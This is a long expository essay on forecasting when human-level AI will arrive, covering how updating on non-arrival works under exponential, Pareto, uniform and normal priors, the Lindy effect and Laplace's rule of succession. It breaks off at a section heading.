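# Priors and reference classes for the arrival date of human-level AI, and why forecasts can look unchanged after decades

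## Forecasts of AI's arrival and the claim that they never change

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a person. The field's founders began predicting its arrival in the 1950s, and futurists, philosophers and professional forecasters later did the same. A forecast usually gives a year, sometimes with a probability, such as an even chance by 2050. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it gives.

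A common complaint is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, writes that when computers were new, people often expected such machines in about twenty years, and that the date has since receded "at a rate of one year per year". He suggests that forecasters may choose twenty years because it is close enough to get attention and far enough off to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the rest of a forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

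The mathematician I. J. Good is a useful example because he published several forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, quotes Good in 1959 guessing that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 Good named 1978, sixteen years away, for a machine-driven explosion in science. In 1970 he put an "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994, twenty-four years away, give or take ten years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in 2026 a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, which was also twenty-four years away.

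Some of the better-known quotations are weaker evidence. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but the same passage lists kinds of work in which people would keep a comparative advantage, and Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Marvin Minsky denied making the "three to eight years" forecast that a 1970 magazine article attributed to him.

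If the complaint that forecasts never change is roughly right, something other than evidence seems to have produced them, because the world of 2000 differed from the world of 1970 in ways that bear on the question. The research group AI Impacts draws this inference in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, noting that "at a minimum, time has passed". *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, contains an earlier version of the argument, which treats barely changing predictions as weak evidence that forecasters follow their incentives rather than their information.

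AI Impacts then withdraws part of the inference, saying that the evidence against the forecasters is not as strong as it may seem because there appear to be reasonable prior distributions over the date of AI that "look the same after seeing time pass". The page gives no example or derivation, so it is unclear which distributions behave this way and whether anyone has a good reason to hold one. It is also unclear how much the point excuses forecasters, since they have had much more to go on than the passing of time.

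### Updating on the fact that nothing has happened

A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution they hold afterwards. The only evidence considered here is non-arrival, meaning that human-level AI has not appeared by a certain date.

An imaginary forecaster in 1960 has 100 points of probability to assign to the arrival of human-level AI. She puts ten points on each of the eight decades from the 1960s to the 2030s, spread evenly over the years, and the remaining twenty on AI never arriving. This is not a serious view of AI, but it makes the arithmetic easy. Her median date is the year by which half of the probability has accumulated. The first five decades hold fifty points, so her median is 2010 and her horizon, the time from the forecast to the median, is fifty years.

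The survival function, S(t), is the probability that AI has not arrived t years after the start. Hers begins at 1 and drops by 0.01 a year, so S(20) is 0.8. After eighty years it stays at 0.2, the probability she gives to AI never arriving.

In 1980, after twenty years without AI, she crosses out the 1960s and the 1970s, which leaves 80 percentage points. Probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so she divides each remaining one by 0.8. Each remaining decade now has 12.5 percent and "never" has 25 percent. Conditioning on non-arrival only removes the years that have passed and scales up the remaining probabilities, keeping their proportions the same. If S(t) is the original probability that AI has not arrived after t years, then the probability that it will not arrive in the next s years, given that it has not arrived in the first t, is S(t + s) / S(t).

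If she repeats the exercise every twenty years, she gets these figures:

| Year of forecast | Chance AI ever arrives | Chance in the next decade | Hazard rate per year | Median date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 80% | 10% | 1.0% | 2010 | 50 years |
| 1980 | 75% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 2020 | 40 years |
| 2000 | 67% | 17% | 1.7% | 2030 | 30 years |
| 2020 | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 2040 | 20 years |

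The hazard rate is the chance per year that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. In this example it equals 1 / (100 − t), and it more than doubles between 1960 and 2020 even though nothing encouraging has happened. Over the same period, the chance that AI ever arrives falls. These changes seem contradictory, but both follow from crossing out the decades that have passed without AI, which gives "never" and each remaining decade a larger share of the remaining probability.

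Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked through the same arithmetic with a desk. A letter has an 80 percent chance of being in one of the desk's eight drawers. This is equivalent to the letter certainly being in one of ten drawers, two of which are locked. After four drawers have been searched and found empty, six remain, and four of those can be opened. The chance that the letter is in one of those four is two thirds, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is one sixth, just as in the row for 2000.

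People find this hard. None of the 61 students in the first experiment solved the desk problem when it asked for numbers. When the locked drawers were drawn for them, 18 of another 54 students did. Those 54 then tried a problem with the same structure, about waiting for a late bus that may have stopped running, and none solved it. A common mistake was to hold a probability constant, for instance by insisting on 80 percent however many drawers had turned out empty. Waiting for AI is much more like waiting for the bus than searching the desk. Because the subjects were students, the experiment does not show that AI forecasters make the same mistake, but it does show how ignoring the wait could leave a forecast unchanged.

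The median dates in the table also bear on Bostrom's complaint. They recede from 2010 to 2040, half a year per year, although the imaginary forecaster has made no mistake. Under any prior, non-arrival alone can only push the median date later or leave it unchanged. After t years of waiting, the new median is the point m, counted from the same start, at which S(m) = S(t) / 2. Because the survival function S never rises, m cannot come before the old median. A receding date is therefore no reason to fault a forecaster, and the remaining complaint is about how fast it recedes. The horizon stays constant only if the date recedes by a full year every year, and hers recedes at half that rate.

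A prior does not change, and a forecaster could write down her 1960 distribution again in 2020. When AI Impacts refers to priors that look the same, the thing that may look the same is the distribution of the time remaining, given that AI has not yet arrived. In the example this distribution does change, since it covers eight decades in 1960 and only two in 2020. For it to look the same, S(t + s) / S(t) would have to be the same for every t, either with s fixed, as for the exponential distribution, or with s a fixed multiple of the time already waited, as for the Pareto.

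### Median and mean

People often say that they have "a two-year timeline" for AI without saying what the two years measure. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a short post by Koby Lewis on the forum LessWrong, explains why the figure cannot be a mean, the average of all possible arrival dates weighted by probability, for anyone who gives some probability to "never". A mean needs a number for every outcome, and "never" either has no number or counts as infinity, so even a small chance of it makes the mean undefined or infinite.

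The median avoids this problem because it depends only on where the halfway point falls. The 1960 forecaster's median is the same whether she puts her last twenty points on the year 2300 or on never. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, which is what the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and the best-known survey of AI researchers report. There is no median date only when "never" has more than half of the probability. This happens to the imaginary forecaster soon after 2020, and by 2030 she has ten points left on arrival and twenty on never.

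The alternative is to average only over the cases in which AI arrives. In 1960 this conditional mean is 2000, ten years before her median, though the beliefs are the same. Medians can also be conditional, and published forecasts do not always make this obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is a conditional median. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. If the figures all belonged to one person, that person would have a 40 percent chance by 2050 and, using the panel's later date of 2065, a 60 percent chance by then. An even chance would fall in the late 2050s, making the horizon over thirty years instead of twenty-four. Good's 1959 forecast of twenty years was similarly conditional on the event happening within a century, which he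 thought "odds on".

People can mean different things when they "predict" the arrival of AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person may give the year by which AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it seems almost certain.

### What exactly is supposed to arrive

Horizons are also hard to compare because the forecasts often concern different events. AI Impacts gives the example of two researchers who answered the same interviewer. Pei Wang took the question to be about machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson replaced it with a question about when AI could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. If a short survey had asked them only for a year, nobody would have noticed that they were answering different questions.

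Surveys usually supply a definition, most often under the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not they have been adopted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that mostly used a lower bar for HLMI, requiring machines that can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work.

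Forecasts can differ greatly depending on how the event is defined. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked different groups of researchers two versions of nearly the same question. Those asked about HLMI gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, gave an even chance by 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would still be some seventy years from doing every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, though they mention that the second group first had to think about particular occupations, and that only the first was told to assume no major disruption to science. Answers also varied with the wording of the question when the event was the same. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away,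 while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is no more settled. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests adapted from the ones psychologists use on people. Meeting this definition requires breadth, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that a system with strong knowledge can still fail because of poor long-term memory. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial product that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*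 (2026) objects that definitions limited to cognitive tasks are not general, since they leave out abilities such as locomotion. Whether the systems of 2026 count as AGI depends partly on which definition is used.

Good's twenty-four years in 1970 and the panel's twenty-four in 2026 therefore answer different questions, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether anyone ignored evidence. People may also be changing what counts as AGI, a term that *A Definition of AGI* calls "a constantly moving goalpost". If they require more of it as machines improve, forecasters can follow progress closely and still predict the same number of years until it arrives, even without any special prior.

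## Distributions that keep their shape while nothing happens

Even a forecaster who never changes her definition of human-level AI may publish the same forecast decade after decade, and some priors let her do so while still accounting for the time that has passed. Which priors allow this depends on whether the forecast must keep the same number of years remaining or the same ratio of remaining wait to elapsed wait.

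We count years from 1956, when the Dartmouth College workshop that most people take as the beginning of AI research was held. T is the number of years from then until human-level AI arrives, and S(t) is still the probability that T is greater than t.

### The same number of years to go

Suppose the forecaster has waited s years without AI. The chance that at least u more years will pass is S(s + u) / S(s), by the usual rule for updating on non-arrival. On the first day, the chance of waiting at least u years was simply S(u). If the remaining wait is to look exactly as it did on the first day, these must be equal for every s and every u:

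S(s + u) / S(s) = S(u), or S(s + u) = S(s) × S(u)

Setting s and u to one year gives S(2) = S(1)^2, and repeating the step gives S(n) = S(1)^n for any whole number of years. Two half-years make a year, so S(1/2) has to be the square root of S(1), and other fractions of a year work the same way. Since S never rises, it has no room to stray between these points. With λ standing for −ln S(1), the result is

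S(t) = e^(−λt)

The exponential distribution has the same hazard rate, λ, in every year. Statisticians call it memoryless because the remaining wait does not depend on the time already waited. The forecast horizon, or median remaining wait, is the m at which e^(−λm) equals one half, so m = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. This horizon stays the same however long people have already waited. A constant horizon of twenty years needs a λ of 0.0347, which gives a 3.4 percent chance of arrival in each year.

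Physicists use the same curve for radioactive atoms, where the median is the half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, which applies the curve to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks, adds that only an exponential has the same median remaining life from every starting point. This is very nearly right. Only an exponential keeps the whole distribution of remaining life the same, but other distributions can keep the median the same. For example, a forecaster could spread half of her probability evenly over the first twenty years, a quarter evenly over the next twenty, an eighth over the twenty after that, and so on. Her survival function would halve every twenty years from any starting point, so her median would always be twenty years away. But her hazard rate would climb from 2.5 percent a year to 5 percent during each block and then drop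 back, and it is hard to think of a reason to expect that pattern for AI.

The exponential also assumes that AI will eventually arrive, and even a modest doubt about that keeps the forecast from staying constant. Suppose the forecaster puts 10 points out of 100 on "never" and spreads the other 90 exponentially, with a median of twenty years. After seventy years without AI, the 90 points have shrunk to about 8, while the 10 are still 10. She now puts the chance that AI will never arrive at about 10 in 18, or 56 percent.

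### The same multiple of the time already waited

Now let the remaining wait grow in proportion to the wait so far. The chance that the total wait exceeds c times x, given that it has already exceeded x, must then depend on c and not on x:

P(T > cx | T > x) = S(cx) / S(x) = g(c)

A wait can grow sixfold by first doubling and then tripling, so g(6) has to be g(2) × g(3), and in general g(cd) = g(c) × g(d). This is the equation for the exponential again, except that the waiting times multiply where before they added. The same argument solves it, and the answer is

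P(T > cx | T > x) = c^(−α)

for some positive number α. This is the Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, and its property is scale invariance. It may help to think of it as an exponential on an odd clock, which ticks once each time the wait doubles. The chance that AI arrives before the next tick is always 1 − 2^(−α).

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, explains scale invariance with a pair of questions. If there have been 20 years of effort without AGI, what is the chance of success in the next 20? If there have been 30 years of effort, what is the chance in the next 30? Under a Pareto the answers are the same. (The report gives the chance of arrival before the elapsed time doubles as 1 − α/2. This is a misprint for 1 − 2^(−α), and the two agree only when α is 1.)

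The median total wait is the c at which c^(−α) equals one half, times x, so the median time remaining is

x(2^(1/α) − 1)

When α is 1, the median remaining wait equals x, the time already waited, so after seventy years without AI the median is another seventy years. When α is 2, the median is 0.41x, and when α is 1/2, it is 3x. The hazard rate is α/x, so it falls as x grows.

With a Pareto distribution, the forecast depends heavily on the date from which the forecaster starts counting. Davidson mostly counts from 1956 but also tries 2000. With α at 1, a forecaster in 2026 who counts from 1956 has a horizon of seventy years, while one who agrees about everything else but counts from 2000 has a horizon of twenty-six. If both used an exponential distribution with the same hazard rate, their forecasts would be identical whichever start dates they chose.

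### Four priors, seventy years

Four imaginary forecasters each choose a prior and then learn only that AI has not arrived. The first uses an exponential distribution with a median of twenty years, and the second uses a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The third spreads her probability evenly from 1956 to 2056. The fourth uses a normal distribution centred on 1996 with a standard deviation of twenty years.

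| Prior | Median years left, 1976 | 2006 | 2026 | Chance within 20 years, 1976 | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pareto | 20 | 50 | 70 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Uniform | 40 | 25 | 15 | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Normal | 24 | 10 | 7 | 41% | 78% | 91% |

In the uniform row, fifty years of the century are left in 2006, so the median is twenty-five years away and the next twenty years hold 40 percent of the remaining probability. For the normal distribution, about 31 percent of the probability lies beyond 2006 and about half of that lies beyond 2016, so the median is ten years away.

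Only the exponential forecaster says "twenty years" every time. In 1976 the Pareto forecaster gives the same median and the same chance of arrival within twenty years, but by 2026 the Pareto forecaster's median wait is fifty years longer. Scale invariance is a property of the Pareto distribution, so it can't justify a run of twenty-year forecasts. Bostrom complained that the predicted date recedes by a year every year, as the exponential forecaster's does. The Pareto forecaster's date recedes twice as fast, from 1996 in the 1976 forecast to 2056 in 2006 and 2096 in 2026.

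The steady row doesn't show how badly the exponential forecaster has done. In 1956 she would have given an 82 percent chance of human-level AI by 2006 and a 91 percent chance by 2026. It did not arrive by either date, yet her forecast of the remaining wait is the same as it was in 1956.

Forecasts with similar medians can also differ greatly about the near future. In 1976 the Pareto forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of AI within five years and the normal forecaster gives 8 percent, although their medians are only four years apart. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen's conclusion that a Pareto distribution suggests putting much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median. They were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI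 needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compare this moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, rather than taking off. Predicting this earlier moment makes a Pareto easier to defend, because the first clear sign might come at any time, whereas a technology that shows no sign of being close is unlikely to arrive next year.

### A prior spread over centuries

A forecast can also stay nearly the same because the prior is very wide. Davidson tabulates a prior with a median of 300 years, a one-third chance that AI takes more than 600 years, and a one-fifth chance that it takes more than 1,200. The formula S(t) = 300 / (300 + t) reproduces these figures. It gives a 5.9 percent chance of AI within twenty years for a forecast made in 1976, 5.4 percent in 2006 and 5.1 percent in 2026.

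The shape of the distribution hardly matters here. Someone who spread her probability evenly over a thousand years would raise her estimate from 2.0 percent in 1976 to 2.2 percent in 2026, a change just as small but in the other direction. Fifty years are a small part of the range that either forecaster thought possible, so ruling them out changes little.

A wide prior cannot explain why a forecast stays at twenty years, or even fifty, because the median under Davidson's example is 320 years away in 1976 and 370 in 2026. If someone's median is twenty years away, twenty uneventful years rule out half of their probability, and whether their horizon stays the same depends on how the other half is distributed. A wide prior better explains sceptics who give human-level AI a few percent chance of arriving in the next couple of decades and give the same estimate a generation later.

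### The Lindy effect

The Pareto distribution is the mathematics behind the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting. The name comes from a 1964 anecdote about how the regulars at Lindy's, a delicatessen, predicted comedians' future careers. Benoît Mandelbrot stated the effect as a law in 1982. Nassim Taleb later gave the example of a book that has been in print for forty years and can expect another forty. If it survives ten more, it can then expect another fifty. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) calls such things anti-aging because their expected remaining lifetimes grow as they get older. Applied to the wait for human-level AI, the effect would suggest that after seventy years without it, many more are to come.

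Toby Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that people use the name for several different claims. The broad claim is that remaining life grows with age, which holds for any distribution whose hazard rate keeps falling. The exponential is the boundary case, since its hazard rate is constant and remaining life doesn't change with age. The narrow claim is that remaining life equals age. The distribution is then a Pareto with α = 1 if "remaining life" means the median, or α = 2 if it means the mean. After seventy years of waiting, α = 1 gives a median of another seventy years and an infinite mean, while α = 2 gives a mean of another seventy years and a median of twenty-nine. Two people could therefore both say they had applied the Lindy effect to AI and give median arrival dates forty-one years apart.

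Ord uses α for the exponent of the survival function, but Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, a paper about how long traces of alien technology might last, use it for the exponent of the probability density. Their α is therefore one larger than Ord's for the same curve.

A Pareto distribution for the wait for AI can come from an unknown but constant hazard rate, or from ignorance alone, by an argument from the astrophysicist Richard Gott that Ord sets out. Someone with no idea how long a thing will last might give equal probability to every order of magnitude, as much to a life of 10 to 100 years as to one of 100 to 1,000. The density is then proportional to 1/t. Ruling out the years already past does not turn this into a forecast, because the remaining area under the curve is still infinite and there is no median. Gott then treats the present as a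 random moment in the thing's whole life. The longer that life is, the less likely any particular moment is, which adds another factor of 1/t. The density becomes proportional to 1/t², which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

Gott tested a related rule, which gives a 95 percent chance that a thing's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper came out. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted range. For human-level AI in 2026, counting from 1956, the rule gives a remaining wait of between about two and 2,730 years. That range is probably right, but it is too wide to be much use.

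*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* disputes the assumption that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. It concludes that Gott's rule follows from that assumption only for someone who does not know how old the thing is, which leaves the rule "shorn of predictive power". Anyone who counts the wait for human-level AI from 1956 knows its age. A good record like the one for the plays is also less impressive than it looks. Ord shows that if you guessed, in every year of each person's life, that they had as long left as they had already lived, half of your guesses would be too high and half too low, even though you would be telling ten-year-olds that they had ten years left and eighty-year-olds that they had eighty.

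Gott could check his predictions about plays because the plays eventually closed. Human-level AI arrives only once, so there is no collection of past waits from which to draw a survival curve. The Lindy effect here can only be what Ord calls epistemic, a statement about what someone with a certain prior ought to believe. Experiments cannot refute it, so the argument has to be about whether the prior is sensible.

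### After five hundred years of failure

One way to have that argument is to imagine a much longer wait. Few people have strong feelings about whether the hazard rate is 2 or 4 percent, but most have some idea of what they would think if researchers had tried and failed for centuries. Davidson tests several distributions this way.

The exponential gives implausible forecasts after a long failure because its median remaining wait never changes. A forecaster who started in 1956 with a twenty-year median would still expect a median wait of twenty years after 500 years without success, although she would initially have put the chance of so long a wait at about 1 in 34 million. Davidson considers a lower rate, a 1 in 300 chance each year, and finds it reasonable at first but not after 10,000 years of sustained effort. The exponential suits the decay of an atom because physicists have measured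 its half-life, but nobody has measured the hazard rate for AI, and a long failure is evidence that the rate is low.

The normal distribution is worse because its hazard rate keeps rising. If AI had still not arrived by 2456, five hundred years after the start, the forecaster who expected it around 1996 would have a median about seven months away. After 10,000 years, the median would be about ten days away. As Davidson says, following Fallenstein and Mennen, people should not become more confident of success each year after centuries of failure.

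The question has no answer under the uniform distribution, which assigns no probability to dates after 2056. Shortly before then, the forecaster would have been certain that AI was about to arrive, and afterwards she has no probability left to update. The forecaster of 1960 with eight equal decades avoided this only by reserving twenty percentage points for "never". Davidson accepts a uniform prior where there is a real end-point, a date by which people can be confident that AI will exist. Without such a date, the end-point is arbitrary, and so is the probability assigned to each year before it.

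The Pareto forecaster's estimates stay reasonable after a long wait. After 500 years without AI, her median is another 500, and after 10,000 years her chance of AI in the next twenty is 0.2 percent. Her early estimates are harder to defend. Because her distribution is scale invariant, with α at 1 she must have given an even chance of success in the second year of research after seeing only the first year fail, and an even chance in the second month after seeing only the first month fail. If she had started with a minimum wait of one year, she would have put the chance of getting to 2026 without AI at 1 in 70. Davidson objects that people had good reason to expect AI to be hard before anyone had tried, since ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first few years. The report compares her early estimates to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one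 more. Once a wait has lasted much longer than anyone expected, the failures outweigh the first guess and a Pareto becomes a good approximation.

### Priors that change slowly

A prior can avoid both faults. Adding a fixed number of years, β, to the time waited gives

S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α

and the median time remaining becomes (β + t)(2^(1/α) − 1). The horizon then rises in a straight line from a starting value that need not be zero. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which uses the lengths of strikes as its example, identifies this as the distribution with a linearly increasing median. Davidson's example with the 300-year median belongs to the same family, with β at 300 and α at 1.

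When α is large, the line is nearly flat. With α = 10 and β = 279, the median wait is twenty years in 1956. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived, the median wait rises to 21 years in 1976, 24 in 2006 and 25 in 2026. It reaches 56 years after 500 years of failure, and about 740 after 10,000. This forecaster learns from failure, but slowly, and for the first seventy years her forecasts would be hard to tell from those of someone who always says "twenty years or so".

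This is probably the best case for AI Impacts' claim about reasonable priors that look the same after time passes. The exponential is the prior that looks exactly the same, with the same number of years left, but few people would defend it after a long enough wait. Priors close to it are easier to defend, but they need a large α. That means being fairly sure from the start what the hazard rate is, here about 3.6 percent a year, and it is hard to see how anyone in 1956 could have been. With α at 1 and the same twenty-year horizon in 1956, the forecaster is much less sure of the rate, and by 2026 her horizon has grown to ninety years.

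### The shape of recent forecasts

The curves that forecasters draw in the 2020s look different again. In the 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord collects several of them and finds much the same shape in each, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail to the right. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80 percent range is from 3 to 100 years away.

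A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *to what extent is your agi timeline bimodal or otherwise* explains why a forecast might have both a peak and a tail. Someone might think that AGI will probably arrive before 2050, but that if it doesn't, it must be impossible or need much more advanced technology than she had supposed, or civilisation must have collapsed. The hazard rate of such a curve rises at first and falls later, so years without AGI can make it seem closer for a while and then further away.

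The forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shows the effect on the horizon most clearly. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away when Ord wrote. Ord divides this forecast's probability by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later.

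Suppose that January 2029 arrives without such AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. Of the original 100 percentage points of probability, 72 remain, and the 35 assigned to the next term are 49 percent of them. The median therefore falls just after January 2033, four years away, as it was in 2026. If the next term also passes without such AI, 37 points remain, and the 13 assigned to the following term are 35 percent of them. The median then lies beyond January 2037, more than four years away, and the horizon grows from there.

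## Priors when the rate of success is unknown

An exponential prior requires a known hazard rate for AI, and in 1956 nobody knew it. A forecaster can instead spread her probability over many possible rates and use the years without AI to narrow them down. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the best-known rule for doing this in the eighteenth century, and several attempts to forecast AI from elapsed time alone start from it.

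### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined a series of trials that each succeed with the same probability, p, when nobody knows what p is. To represent this ignorance, Laplace used a uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. If the forecaster knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Since she doesn't, she averages this over every value of p from 0 to 1:

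S(n) = ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1)

This is a survival function, with trials in place of years. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is S(n + 1) / S(n), or (n + 1) / (n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1 / (n + 2). She would get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes. Davidson points out that without these "virtual" observations, someone who had seen the sun rise three times would be certain that it would rise a fourth.

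Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took the earth to be about 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 sunrises without a failure and a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun would not rise tomorrow. Many people thought the estimate absurd and rejected the rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that they ignored Laplace's explanation that the figure was for someone who knew only the count, and that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. An AI forecast from this rule is likewise for someone who knows only how long people have tried and failed.

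Davidson applies the rule to AI by treating every calendar year since 1956 as a trial. By 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66. The chance of continued failure over the sixteen years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 percent. A forecaster who repeats the calculation in 2026, after 70 failures, gets 1/72 for the next year, 12 percent for the next ten years, and a median arrival date 71 years away.

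Laplace's rule gives absurdly high probabilities when applied at the start of AI research, although the figures above look moderate. In 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within one year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson objects that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that people knew this before anyone tried to build AI. The rule leaves out this knowledge, so a forecaster who relies on it has no reason for scepticism except the observed failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing about p, lowers the ten-year figure only to 82 percent.

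The answers also depend on what counts as a trial. The rule gives the first trial an even chance of success however short it is, so a forecaster who divides the first decade into months gives AI an even chance of arriving in the first month.

| Length of a trial | Chance within ten years, 1956 | Chance within ten years, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
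| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |

By 2026 the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast, but the start date still does. For the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, Davidson gets 7 percent by counting from the industrial revolution in 1800 and 43 percent by counting from 2000. The forecaster's initial optimism also still affects the forecast, though this is harder to notice. A forecaster who started in 1956 with a median of 300 years would give AI a 2.6 percent chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives after the same failures.

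Early optimism does more damage if the forecaster allows that AI might never arrive. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes how the biologist J. B. S. Haldane changed Laplace's rule in 1932. Haldane gave half of the prior probability to the law having no exceptions and spread the other half as Laplace had. After n cases that fit the law, the chance that the next one breaks it is then 1 / (n + 2)² instead of 1 / (n + 2). Haldane thought this was a more reasonable estimate of how far to trust an induction.

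For AI, the law without exceptions would be that every year fails. Someone who gave this law an even chance in 1956, and otherwise used Laplace's prior, would be 98.6 percent sure of it in 2026 and would put the chance of AI in the next year at 1 in 5,184. If they had started at 10 percent, they would now be 89 percent sure. Laplace's prior gave a seventy-year wait a chance of only 1 in 71, whereas the law made it certain, so the wait is strong evidence for the law. If they had used the prior with the 300-year median instead of Laplace's, the 10 percent would have risen only to 12 percent.

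### A rule that needs no trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, fix the rule's dependence on trial length. In their example, two seismologists have seen no earthquakes in an imaginary region for ten years and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats a decade as one trial and gets two thirds. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because, before looking at any records, Ada gave a quiet decade an even chance and Byron gave it one chance in eleven. As the trials get shorter, the calculated chance of another quiet decade approaches one half.

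Sevilla and Erdil replace trials with a hazard rate, λ, in continuous time. If a forecaster knows nothing about λ, her beliefs about it should not change when she measures it per month instead of per year. Only a prior density proportional to 1/λ meets this condition. It gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight, so rates between 0.1 and 1 percent a year get the same weight as rates between 1 and 10 percent. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total weight is infinite, which makes the prior improper. It can still produce a proper forecast once there is enough evidence. After k events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−k).

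This doesn't work for AI, because k is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 that AI will not arrive, however large t is. Seventy years without AI are strong evidence against a rate of 10 percent a year, but almost no evidence against one in a million or one in a billion. Infinitely many ranges of still lower rates have the same weight, and together they outweigh everything else.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual success to the record, as though AI had already arrived once:

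P(no AI in the next t years, given none in the last T) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

Two derivations lead to this formula. One makes the trials in Laplace's rule infinitely short. The other uses a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. The formula is the Pareto distribution with α = 1. From 1956 to 2026, T is 70, so the chance of no AI in the next ten years is 1 / (1 + 10/70), or 87.5 percent, and the chance of AI is 12.5 percent.

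The virtual success is an assumption about λ, not an observation. Adding it is equivalent to replacing the 1/λ prior with a flat one, which gives rates between 1 and 2 a year a hundred times as much weight as rates between 0 and 0.01 a year. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. They warn against using the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the observation period is long enough to outweigh the prior. Whether seventy years is long enough for AI depends on how hard people in 1956 could reasonably have expected AI to be, which the rule doesn't take into account.

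The forecast also depends on the number of virtual successes. With half a virtual success, the chance that human-level AI arrives in the ten years after 2026 is 6.5 percent, and with two it is 23 percent.

For earthquakes, a long enough record makes the choice of prior unimportant. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the following seven and a half years. Using the last three such earthquakes, they get 38 percent with the 1/λ prior and 24 percent with Laplace's rule in monthly trials. Using fourteen, going back to 1906, and yearly trials for Laplace's rule, they get 44 and 40 percent. Forecasts of human-level AI can't draw on such a record, because they are about the first event of its kind.

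### Why failure lowers the estimated rate

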